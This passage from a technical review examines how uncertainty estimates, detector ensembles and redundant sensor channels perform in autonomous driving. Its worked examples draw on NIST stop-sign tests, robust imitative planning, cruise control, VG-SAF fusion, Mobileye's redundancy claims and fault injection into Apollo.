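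Vassilev and colleagues write that many scenarios in the first set passed, but they give no pass rate for either set. The eight failures therefore show what can go wrong but not how often, and they cannot be used to rank weather against obstacles. A detector's outputs also vary by chance. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticise current evaluation measures for ignoring this variation and propose a distance-based measure that accounts for it.

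### Two approaches with a real car

The team also drove a test car towards a real stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. A human controlled the car throughout, so the detectors' output did not affect the driving.

In the first run, at 10 miles per hour or less, the stopping distance was about 6 metres. The mean rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign and mostly stayed there until 12 metres. At about 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it rose above 0.75 again at 7 metres. The standard deviation rose sharply during the drop, so a disagreement alarm could have caught this fault. A tracker that used detections from earlier images might have kept track of the sign during the drop, but the study scores each image separately.

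In the second run, the car travelled at 25 miles per hour and needed just under 20 metres to stop. The mean was close to 0 from 39 metres until the car reached that stopping distance, and it passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. This time the standard deviation was also close to 0 while the car still had room to stop, because all five detectors had missed the sign.

The two runs show that both kinds of failure occur outside the simulator. They provide little evidence about the effect of speed, because the person may have hidden a different part of the sign each time. Neither run tested fog or darkness.

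### When all five detectors agree because all fail

Suppose a detector gives 0.9 when it finds the sign and 0 when it does not. As fog thickens, fewer of the five detectors find it.

| Detectors that find the sign | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The standard deviation rises and then falls back to 0. An alarm set at 0.20 would sound while between one and four detectors found the sign, and stop once none did. Disagreement therefore signals partial failure, and a car driving into gradually thickening fog might get the warning in time. If the sign is invisible from the start, as in the 25 mph run, the car gets no warning before the danger.

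In test 438, the detectors disagreed less as detection got worse. Between 43.55 and 34.55 metres, their mean score was about 0.65 and they disagreed strongly. At 31.55 metres, the mean had dropped to 0.15 and the disagreement had narrowed, although the car was closer to the sign and the weather was clear. Vassilev and colleagues describe the disagreement in test 842 as very wide over almost the whole approach, but it must have been narrow at the stopping limit, because five scores with a mean of 0.02 have a standard deviation of at most 0.04.

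The researchers recognise the problem and treat a low mean combined with a low standard deviation as a sign of "systemic failure". This works in a test, where they know that a stop sign is present. On the road, five detectors also produce a low mean and low standard deviation whenever there is no stop sign, which is most of the time, so a car cannot brake for every such result.

The raw scores might help separate the two cases. Five scores of 0.15 could mean a barely visible sign, whereas five scores of 0.01 suggest an empty road. The method discards this difference by setting every score below 0.20 to 0. The team has published its code, so others could repeat the analysis with a lower cutoff.

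Vassilev and colleagues call the standard deviation a "heuristic surrogate" for the detectors' unknown uncertainty, and the caution is justified. They call their method a deep ensemble, but its members differ in design as well as through chance in training, so they also assign confidence differently. If four detectors give a clear sign 0.95 and the fifth always gives clear signs 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.14 even in perfect weather with nothing wrong. A developer would have to measure this normal level before using the standard deviation as an alarm.

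Detectors with different designs may fail on different images, so their disagreement can provide a warning when identical designs would all be wrong together. But the variety in this test is limited, because three of the five detectors belong to the DETR family, the other two are successive versions of YOLO, and all five were trained to recognize stop signs on the same photographs.

The car needs information from outside the ensemble to recognise a failure that all five members share. A map could record that there is a stop sign at the junction, although it would not help with a temporary sign at roadworks. Another sensor might detect a flat plate on a post even if it could not read it. NIST's test car carried LiDAR and radar, but the study used only the camera. Adding a LiDAR to the same simulations would not show how useful it is in bad weather. According to the documentation of Scenic,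 a tool for writing driving scenarios, CARLA's cloud and rain settings affect only the colour camera, so a simulated LiDAR would work as well in a downpour as on a dry day.

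## What happens when uncertainty reaches the controller

A person drove the NIST test car, so the detectors' disagreement could not make it brake. Three other systems let uncertainty change how a car drives. One uses it to choose a path, another to set the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the third to weight each part of the camera image and the LiDAR data. Their developers tested them mainly in the CARLA simulator with the car driving itself, so the results cover driving as well as detection.

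### Choosing a path by its worst score

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning (RIP). Several networks learn from an expert's recorded drives which paths the expert would be likely to take in a given scene. In CARLA they all receive the same LiDAR data, so they form a same-input ensemble. Each network scores a candidate path by the logarithm of its probability density, so a score lower by 1 means the path is about 2.7 times less likely.

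The planner has to combine these scores. This example uses three networks and two paths.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −6 |
| B | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.33 | −4 |

Averaging the networks' scores selects path A, while the worst-case rule selects path B. Suppose the car has reached its first roundabout and path A leads straight across the central island. Two networks may score A highly because going straight was normal at every junction in training. The third assigns A a likelihood about 150 times lower, so the worst-case rule rejects A despite the other two scores.

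A low score from one network can also change the average's choice, because the rule averages logarithms. If the third network's score for A fell below −8, the average would choose B too. Averaging the probabilities themselves would keep A ahead however low the third network's value fell, because the other two values are high enough. The two rules in the table therefore disagree only when the third network's score for A is moderately low.

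Under the worst-case rule, one badly trained network can determine the car's path, and adding networks raises the chance of including a bad one. Filos and colleagues mention softer rules that use a low quantile of the scores instead of the minimum. Neither averaging the scores nor taking the minimum helps if every network gives the same dangerous path a high score, as could happen when a blocked LiDAR makes the road appear empty.

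RIP also uses the variance of a path's scores to detect unfamiliar scenes. In the example, the variance is 5.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The planner checks the variance of its chosen path, so a car that picks B raises no alarm even though the networks' scores for A differed widely.

### Unfamiliar roads and warnings before a crash

Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts and traffic not found in that town. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an infraction. "Best score" means choosing the path that any one network rates highest. The last row is calculated from the numbers of trials.

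| Test | Trials | One network | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| All | 270 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 69.6 | 68.9 |

The average and worst-case rules did equally well overall, about 17 points better than a single network. The best-score rule also used an ensemble but did no better than a single network, so the benefit came from letting one network's low score count against a choice that another network favored. The car still failed on most roundabouts.

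To test whether disagreement predicts failure, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds earlier. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 54 metres in that time, slightly more than its stopping distance on wet asphalt. The researchers found that RIP's variance was useful for detecting these crashes and that a single network's own score was not. They plot the result but do not state how often the variance missed a crash or gave a false warning.

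Later evidence from real cars is much less encouraging. *Shifts* (2021) released 600,000 scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex, for predicting where vehicles will go next. Its test scenes include cities and kinds of weather missing from the training scenes. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compared methods for recognising such scenes. A score of 50% is chance, as in the HMC tests on unfamiliar images.

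| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| RIP, first type of network, one / five networks | 52.8% / 52.1% |
| RIP, second type of network, one / five networks | 51.8% / 50.9% |
| Statistical model of the network's features | 56.8% |
| Gradient method | 71.0% |

De Vita and colleagues devised the gradient method, which needs no ensemble. It divides the last five seconds of a vehicle's movement in two and predicts the second half from the first. It then calculates how sensitive the prediction error is to the network's internal features. High sensitivity suggests an unfamiliar scene. The size of the prediction error alone scored only 51.0%.

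The 2020 and 2026 results can both be right. A sunny street in Tel Aviv counts as unfamiliar in the dataset but may be easy to drive, so variance could stay low there and still rise before a crash. But a car that relied on RIP's variance to detect that it had left its training conditions would do little better than guessing. Neither study included a sensor fault, and RIP assumes that the car always has its exact position, so it offers no protection against the GPS fault that Lee and colleagues' car survived by switching to a camera network.

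### A following distance that depends on variance

*Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (Li, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed unless the vehicle ahead is too close. Six networks with different designs take images from the same two cameras, and each outputs a distance and a variance. The controller uses the mean distance and a total variance, which, as in Lee and colleagues' car, is the variance of the six distance estimates plus the average of the variances the networks output. If all six networks output a standard deviation of 1 metre, but three estimate 18 metres and three estimate 22, the mean is 20 metres and the total standard deviation is 2.2 metres.

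The controller plans three seconds ahead in one-second steps and makes a new plan every half second. It aims for a gap of more than 15 metres with a probability of 80% after one second, 60% after two and 40% after three. If the errors follow a bell curve, this means

predicted gap ≥ 15 m + z × s

where s is the standard deviation of the forecast and z is 0.84, 0.25 and −0.25 for the three steps. The forecast is less certain than the current estimate because the controller works out the speed difference from two uncertain distances. By the paper's formulas, if both distances have the standard deviation σ, then s is 1.7σ after one second, 2.6σ after two and 4.1σ after three. The predicted gap must then be at least the following.

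| Standard deviation now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 15.0 m | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| 1 m | 16.5 m | 15.7 m | 14.0 m |
| 4 m | 20.8 m | 17.7 m | 10.8 m |

Over the first second of each plan, greater uncertainty makes the car keep a larger gap. Three seconds ahead, the required probability is below 50%, so greater uncertainty lets the predicted gap shrink. Li and colleagues relaxed the later steps on purpose, and frequent replanning limits the harm because every new plan applies the strict one-second requirement again. If a developer used the same formula but replanned less often, the car could drive closer when uncertainty is higher.

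The probabilities are for keeping a 15-metre gap, so falling short does not necessarily mean a collision. They hold only if the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, and the controller may break the requirement, at a penalty, when it cannot meet it. The required gap did not increase with speed in the tests. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle covers 15 metres in 0.75 seconds, less than the one-second reaction time in the NIST calculation.

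Li and colleagues trained the networks on images of one black saloon car at noon in clear weather, at distances of up to 25 metres. They then ran 56 simulated tests in which the vehicle ahead copied speeds from real German motorways. In each test, the following car started 5 metres behind that vehicle and 5 metres per second faster, which put it one second from a collision. It restored a safe gap within four seconds, and for most of the simulated time it was more than four seconds from a collision.

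The test with unfamiliar input was a single drive in which a red fire engine replaced the saloon and the weather changed to heavy rain at sunset, with raindrops blocking the cameras' view. The total variance became large, and the car slowed to below its set speed. That is the intended response, but the paper describes no comparison drive with a single network or with a controller that ignores variance. A fire engine is also bigger than the car the networks learned from. If they judge distance partly by size, they may have underestimated the distance to the fire engine, which would have slowed the car even if the controller ignored variance. A motorcycle would test for the more dangerous error of overestimating distance.

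This design could also create a feedback loop. Beyond 20 metres, the vehicle ahead shrinks to a black pixel in the small images and the variance rises. If the car drops back because the variance is high, the variance may therefore rise further and make the car drop back again. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 7 metres, the required gap is more than 25 metres, the longest distance in the training data.

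### Weighting regions without an ensemble

VG-SAF (Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion), a system from Tao and colleagues in August 2026, adjusts how much it relies on the camera and the LiDAR instead of switching between them. Each sensor's network runs only once per frame, so the system does not measure disagreement between runs. It learns to estimate variance by training on 13 kinds of artificial damage, such as mud on the lens or a blocked sector of the LiDAR, with the severity recorded for each pixel or LiDAR cell.

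During driving, VG-SAF multiplies the features from each region by a factor that falls as the variance V rises:

region factor = exp(−η × V)

The gain η is a positive number that the system learns. For example, if η were 0.1, a region with a variance of 2 would keep 82% of its strength, and a region with a variance of 30 would keep 5%. VG-SAF then divides trust between the two sensors using the 25th percentile of each sensor's regional variances, which shows whether enough good regions remain. A small patch of mud therefore suppresses the features behind it but hardly affects trust in the rest of the image.

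The driving tests used Longest6, a set of 36 simulated routes. The infraction factor is the penalty part of the driving score, and a value of 1 means no infractions.

| Fault | System | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Equal weights | 14.7 | 68.5% | 0.22 |
| Camera | TransFuser | 32.1 | 84.6% | 0.40 |
| Camera | VG-SAF | 42.6 | 91.2% | 0.51 |
| Both sensors | Equal weights | 10.8 | 62.3% | 0.18 |
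| Both sensors | TransFuser | 24.5 | 77.4% | 0.34 |
| Both sensors | VG-SAF | 38.2 | 86.8% | 0.47 |

VG-SAF completed more of each route and also had fewer or milder infractions, so its lead did not come from avoiding infractions by standing still. Noise in the benchmark makes that lead less certain. *TransFuser* (2022), which describes the competing system and introduced Longest6, found that the best and worst scores of one model can differ by 10 to 15 points. Tao and colleagues ran each system three times, and the standard deviations in the table's VG-SAF and TransFuser rows are about 6 to 7 points. VG-SAF leads TransFuser in both of the table's comparisons, but neither lead is significant at the usual 95% level by a simple t-test.

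The equal-weight system scores well below TransFuser even when all sensors work. On CARLA's public leaderboard, its 2022 version scored 26.1, compared with 45.2 for a camera-based TransFuser variant and 61.2 for TransFuser itself. Its low scores under faults are therefore partly due to its design.

Tao and colleagues' comparison also does not test whether weighting beats switching. In the corrupted-camera test, the single-sensor car drives with the corrupted camera, and the table includes no car that switches to its clean LiDAR. Such a car might score badly because it could not tell a red light from a green one. VG-SAF can still use a traffic light in an undamaged part of the image, so there is good reason to expect weighting to do better when the damage is partial. VG-SAF does not have this advantage when the whole image is lost.

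A separate test of the planned path suggests that trust in whole sensors matters more than the region factors. With about half of both sensors' data damaged, the median path error was 1.3 metres without weighting, 0.4 metres with sensor trust alone and 0.3 metres when the region factors were added. The test used random and oval patches of damage that matched none of the 13 training faults exactly. It therefore provides better evidence about unfamiliar faults than the driving tests, which used faults from the training catalogue.

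VG-SAF also responds weakly to one fault that was included in its training. A colour shift raised the camera's variance to only 1.1 times its normal value. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network is insensitive to colour shifts, but the training labels may also contribute. In those labels, colour shifts count as 1% to 7% damage, for which the target variance is at most 1.2 times normal. A label based on how much the pixels change can understate the damage from a small but important change, such as one that makes a traffic light harder to read.

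VG-SAF also outputs an overall uncertainty for its planned path. Tao and colleagues propose sending it to a safety controller, but they describe no such controller in their driving tests. As tested, VG-SAF is meant to keep driving well on bad data and has no rule for deciding when the data are too bad to continue.

### False alarms

An uncertainty alarm that catches every real danger is still useless if false alarms stop the car several times an hour. If software checks the uncertainty 20 times a second and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the 72,000 checks in an hour will produce about seven false alarms. Requiring ten alarms in a row before stopping would remove most false alarms if they were independent, but it would delay the response to a real danger by about half a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres.

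The best published result on false alarms comes from a simple setting. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout to predict when a simulated car would leave its lane. They set the alarm threshold using normal driving, then caused more than 250 failures by simulating night and snow and by adding defects to the driving network. Both methods gave warnings several seconds ahead, and deep ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks in the ensemble.

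The car in these tests only had to keep its lane, and its normal drives were probably much alike, which makes a threshold easy to set. Real traffic varies far more. De Vita and colleagues' best result on the Yandex data was 71%. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar scenes at that level of performance would also falsely flag about 69% of the familiar ones.

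Grewal and colleagues measure performance with the F₃ score, which gives much more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms. Their best configuration reached 94%. A detector that caught every failure would still score 91% if half its alarms were false, so a high F₃ score alone would not show that passengers would find the alarms acceptable.

Filos and colleagues set RIP's threshold to allow a chosen rate of missed dangers. The number of false alarms then depends on how well the variance separates safe scenes from dangerous ones. If it separates them poorly, a strict limit on missed dangers produces constant alarms.

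### The cost of excessive caution

*TransFuser* directly measures the drawbacks caution can have. Its safety rule holds the car back if the LiDAR detects something inside a rectangular box ahead of the car. The developers normally applied the rule only when the car crept forward after a long stop, but they also tested one trained network with the rule applied all the time.

| Test routes | Safety rule | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
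|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 | Only when creeping | 42.5 | 91.0% | 0.46 |
| Longest6 | Always | 49.5 | 90.7% | 0.55 |
| Leaderboard | Only when creeping | 50.6 | 73.8% | 0.68 |
| Leaderboard | Always | 41.9 | 58.6% | 0.77 |

The rule improved the infraction factor on both sets of routes. On Longest6, where the developers had tuned the size of the box, it barely reduced the car's progress. On the leaderboard's secret routes, route completion fell by 15 points and the driving score fell by nearly 9. A cautious rule can therefore seem to have no downside when it is tested on the routes used to tune it.

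How readily a car should respond depends on what the response costs. If p is the probability of real danger, responding is worthwhile when

p × (harm avoided) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose avoiding a crash prevents 1,000 units of harm. Slowing down slightly for no reason does 1 unit of harm, so slowing is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1%. Stopping on a motorway for no reason might do 100 units of harm, because another vehicle could hit the car from behind, so stopping is worthwhile only when p is above 9%. A car should thus slow down early and stop only on stronger evidence. None of the three systems outputs p directly. RIP's variance, the cruise controller's standard deviation and VG-SAF's overall uncertainty are on different scales, and a developer would have to measure how often each value precedes real danger.

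### Fallbacks when the sensor needed for stopping has failed

An alarm is useful only if the car can still do something safe. Filos and colleagues propose that an uncertain car should return control to its driver or switch to a "safe policy", which they don't specify. *Shifts* suggests extra caution or help from a remote operator. Each of these fallbacks has requirements that a sensor failure can leave unmet.

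| Fallback | What it still requires |
|---|---|
| Slow down and stay in lane | The lane's position, from a camera or from LiDAR and a map |
| Stop in lane | Knowledge of the road ahead for the whole braking distance |
| Pull over | A view to the side and behind, and a free place to stop |
| Give control to a person in the car | An attentive driver and time to take over |
| Ask a remote operator | Usable images and a data connection |

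If satellite positioning fails, a car with working cameras and LiDAR can still do most of these things. If the cameras fail, LiDAR can help the car stop without hitting anything, but the car cannot read traffic lights on the way to a better stopping place. The remote operator loses the same images as the software. A person in the car does not depend on the sensors, but the NIST study cites takeover times of up to eight seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 240 metres.

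The cruise control has no source other than the camera for the distance ahead, so after a complete camera failure it could only extrapolate from its last estimates, which would soon become unreliable. By the controller's own formulas, an uncertainty of 1 metre grows to 4.1 metres in three seconds. Braking from 20 metres per second at the controller's limit of 6 metres per second squared takes 3.3 seconds and 33 metres. At TxDOT's gentler rate of 3.4 metres per second squared, it takes 5.9 seconds and 59 metres, so the car would finish the stop without a useful forecast. The car also couldn't tell from its last estimates whether the vehicle ahead had since begun to brake.

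A planner could prepare for a sensor failure by calculating a stopping path several times a second while the sensors work and storing the latest one. If a sensor failed, the car could follow the stored path, using its wheel-speed and inertial sensors to track its own movement. The path would be only as good as the last clean data, so it would suit a sudden failure better than slowly thickening fog, which has no clear point at which the data becomes unreliable.

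The tests do not show whether any of the three systems could carry out such a stop. In a variant of RIP, the car requests demonstrations from an expert when the variance is too high, and its success rate improved as it received more of them. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which drives from the simulator's data instead of the car's sensors, so a sensor failure could not have disabled it.

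## Whether redundant channels fail independently

A car can fall back on a second channel only if the event that disabled the first has left the second working. Suppose a camera channel and a LiDAR channel each miss an object once in 1,000 cases, and the car reacts when either one reports it. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, which is once in a million. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

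P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each channel. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it makes joint misses about a hundred times more frequent.

| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second channel misses an object that the first has missed, p + ρ(1 − p). When errors are rare, this is roughly ρ. With ρ = 0.1 it is about 10%, compared with 0.1% under independence.

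A common cause can produce such a correlation even if neither channel affects the other. Suppose fog is present in 1% of cases, and each channel misses 5% of objects in fog. If each channel's overall miss rate is one in 1,000, it must miss about one in 2,000 objects in clear air. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss about once in 40,000 cases, 25 times as often as they would if their misses were independent overall. Nearly all these joint misses happen in fog. The product rule for combining detectors avoids this error only if its independence assumption holds.

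### Correlated errors in neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly the errors of two neural networks correlate. For each test image they recorded 1 if a network chose the wrong class and 0 if it chose the right one, then correlated the two networks' records. They used small networks and simple images, namely handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They varied whether the networks in a pair shared their training data, their architecture and their method of choosing random starting weights.

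| Pair of networks | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy of each | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Different architecture only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Different data only | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Only separate training data clearly lowered the correlation between the networks' errors, and even that did not reduce joint errors. By the formula above, both networks are wrong on about 6.5% of letters in both the first and last rows, because the lower correlation only offsets the lower accuracy. With independent errors, the figure would be about 1%. On photographs, joint errors rise from 22% to 26%.

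The drop in accuracy is puzzling. Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network trained on half of the available images, so its accuracy should not depend on whether its partner trained on the same half. If the networks with separate data were weaker for some other reason, that weakness could explain part of the fall in correlation.

The networks' confident mistakes were the most strongly correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. For letters, when the networks differed in all three factors, the correlation was 0.27 in the most uncertain group and 1.0 in the two most confident groups. Some of these shared mistakes could be mislabelled images that both networks classified correctly. A disagreement alarm would miss any real shared mistakes, as it did when all five NIST detectors missed the stop sign.

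Training can also make networks less likely to fail together. One method penalizes each network for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from over 91% to about 72%.

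Giving the networks different inputs helped more. To imitate separate sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The table compares these networks with five that all received the same image of a letter. Neither group used the penalty. The last row gives the product of the networks' individual error rates.

| | Same image of a letter | Five views of a digit |
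|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of each network | 91% | 70–82% |
| Accuracy of all five combined | 92% | 89% |
| All five wrong | 4% | 3% |
| All five wrong, if independent | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

Five networks with the same image gained about one point of accuracy, while the five views raised accuracy far above that of any single network. But all five networks with different views still failed together about 30 times as often as independent networks would. The digits were also a harder task for each network, which may itself have lowered the correlation. Views from different angles resemble several cameras more than a camera and a LiDAR, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not directly apply to sensors that work on different physical principles.

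Later work has tested redundant networks in a simulated car but has not measured this correlation. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (August 2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector on the same sensor data in the CARLA simulator and corrupted some of the networks' weights. The car accepted an object only if two of the three networks agreed on its class and closely on its position, so the vote could tolerate one corrupted network. When no two agreed, the car left its speed and acceleration unchanged, which is risky with an obstacle ahead. Wen and colleagues assumed that the sensors always deliver correct data, so their test does not show whether fog or a blocked lens would cause errors in several networks at once.

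### How much testing redundancy saves

Independence would also make a car much cheaper to test. In Germany in 2019, about one person died for every 250 million kilometres driven. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, an automated car must be ten times safer than this, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. That allows one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three times that distance, or 15 billion kilometres, even if no such failure occurs during the test. With one labelled image for every 10 metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

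If two channels fail independently and a death requires both to fail, each can fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, and both will fail together only about once in 5 billion kilometres (71,000 squared). The developer can then test each channel separately on far less data. The table shows how quickly correlation between the channels' failures removes this reduction in testing. The figures for correlations of 0 and 0.01 and for the complete system come from the study, and the others follow from its formula.

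| Correlation between channels | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 million |
| 0.01 | 37 billion |
| 0.1 | 370 billion |
| 0.24 (five views of a digit) | 890 billion |
| 0.58 (separately trained networks) | 2.1 trillion |
| Complete system tested directly | 1.5 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.58, testing the two channels separately would take more images than testing the whole system, because each channel needs its own test set.

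A developer also cannot easily prove that the correlation ρ is low enough. Most of the saving is lost unless ρ is about as small as the failure rate of one channel, 0.000014 per kilometre in this example. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming such a small value takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. This is because joint failures are too rare to observe. A developer who claims independence therefore has to rely largely on how the sensors work and on tests that deliberately provoke failures.

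### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has based its design on this saving. *True Redundancy*, an undated page on its website, describes two development cars, one driving with cameras alone and the other with radar and LiDAR alone. The production car combines them, with the camera channel as its "backbone". Weast proposed the same split. Each channel has to detect every relevant object and build a complete model of the surroundings.

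Mobileye's estimates of how much test data it needs depend on its channels failing independently. Its 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the requirement without further assumptions at more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The company's *True Redundancy* page claims that separate channels reduce hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The square root of a billion is about 32,000, so this is the reduction to expect if the two channels' failure rates can be multiplied. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* uses millions of hours for the comparison instead of hundreds of millions, which would make the reduction much smaller.

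Mobileye writes on its safety methodology page that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. Multiplying them is valid only if the channels fail independently, but Mobileye claims in the same sentence only that separating the sensors "increases" independence.

The 2017 paper uses a weaker condition, which it calls one-sided c-approximate independence. It allows joint failures to be more frequent than independence implies, up to a factor of c:

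P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

This makes Mobileye's case stronger than the simple product does. If c is 10, each channel needs to be only about three times more reliable than under full independence, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2, and most of the saving in test data remains.

It is hard to keep c small as the channels improve. With a correlation of 0.01, c is about 11 if each channel fails once in 1,000 cases, but about 101 if each fails once in 10,000. If engineers eliminate the separate failures and leave the shared ones, c rises further. A bound on c for today's channels may therefore not hold once they improve.

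Mobileye argues on physical grounds that the sensors make different mistakes. Radar works well in bad weather but can misinterpret metal objects, which rarely confuse a camera. In its 2017 paper, Mobileye concedes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but argues that the camera would tend to miss objects while the LiDAR would tend to report ghost objects caused by particles in the air. However, fog that scatters laser pulses can also hide a real object from a LiDAR, so both sensors can miss the same pedestrian. Radar gives a better reason than LiDAR to expect the second channel to keep working in fog.

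Missed objects and false detections also cause a problem when the car has to choose between the channels. Suppose each channel misses one object in 1,000 and reports a nonexistent object in one case in 1,000, with all errors independent.

| The car reacts when | Misses per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an object | 1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two channels report it | 2,000 | 1 |
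| At least two of three channels report it | 3 | 3 |

A simple rule for combining two channels can make either misses or false alarms very rare, but not both. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* and methodology pages do not explain how the car resolves disagreements between its channels, or give a measured correlation between the channels' errors.

The methodology page also describes redundancy within each channel. The camera software can recognise a vehicle by its appearance and, separately, by comparing images from several cameras. These methods may protect against different software mistakes, but fog degrades the input to both. Separate sensors can also share a power supply, a computer or an outdated map, any of which could lead to a common-cause failure.

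### Faults injected into Apollo

A car with two types of sensor does not necessarily have two channels that can each keep it safe. Tian, Ding and colleagues tested this on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). (This group is unrelated to the one that developed UNO.) Apollo processes camera images and LiDAR points with separate networks, then fuses the results.

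The FADE tool simulates 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. Some come from damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens or a weakening laser, and others from the surroundings, such as snow or strong light. FADE draws slanted streaks of random length and transparency over the image to simulate raindrops, and rotates the point cloud to simulate a LiDAR knocked out of alignment by a bumpy road.

FADE first runs Apollo through a simulated traffic scenario without a fault. It repeats the scenario with the fault only if Apollo drives safely, so the fault is the likely cause of any new violation. A genetic algorithm then searches for the most harmful version of the fault. It keeps the four versions that most reduce the time to a possible collision and push the car furthest from its original path, then mixes and alters their settings to create new ones. The search ends when the best four stay the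 same for three generations.

The table gives the average number of violations across 100 scenarios for faults that have a close equivalent in both sensors.

| Fault | In the camera | In the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain | 10.2 | 85.8 (rain or snow) |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Noise from faulty electronics | 33.3 | 51.0 |

Every LiDAR fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault, a broken lens, which caused 34.2. Dust or mist on the lens caused almost none. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's reliance on LiDAR to locate objects. The camera mainly helps to classify them, so it cannot correct a misplaced point cloud. LiDAR cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so it could not compensate for a colour shift in the camera image. In some scenarios Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped,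 and in others it mistook yellow for green and drove on.

Apollo's sensors therefore complement each other more than they back each other up. If a LiDAR fault alone is enough to cause a violation, the formula for joint failure does not apply, and the system will fail about as often as such faults occur, however independent the camera's failures are.

These counts do not measure how often Apollo would crash on the road. The search looks for the worst version of each fault, and random settings produced clearly fewer violations. FADE counts collisions as violations, but also blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light, and failing to reach the destination in time. A car that detected the broken LiDAR and stopped safely could therefore count as a violation. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to future work.

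Tian and colleagues injected faults into both sensors at once only when a single event could cause both, so these are tests of common-cause failure. Turning and moving both sensors, as a rough road might, led to 95.9 violations, hardly more than turning the LiDAR alone. Rain on both sensors led to 38.7, far fewer than the 85.8 for rain or snow on the LiDAR alone. Adding a camera fault should not make the car safer, so the two LiDAR faults probably differed in kind or severity. Tian and colleagues identify strong light as the most serious shared cause because it can overexpose the camera and saturate the LiDAR at the same time, so neither can compensate for the other.

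They then repeated some of the simulated failures with a real Apollo car, using cardboard boxes in place of vehicles and people. For each fault, they selected ten simulated failures and repeated the selection five times.

| Fault on the real car | How they produced it | Simulated failures reproduced, average |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Paper over part of the lens | 60% |
| Dirty lens | Coloured confetti on the lens | 62% |
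| LiDAR moved | Changed mounting position | 80% |
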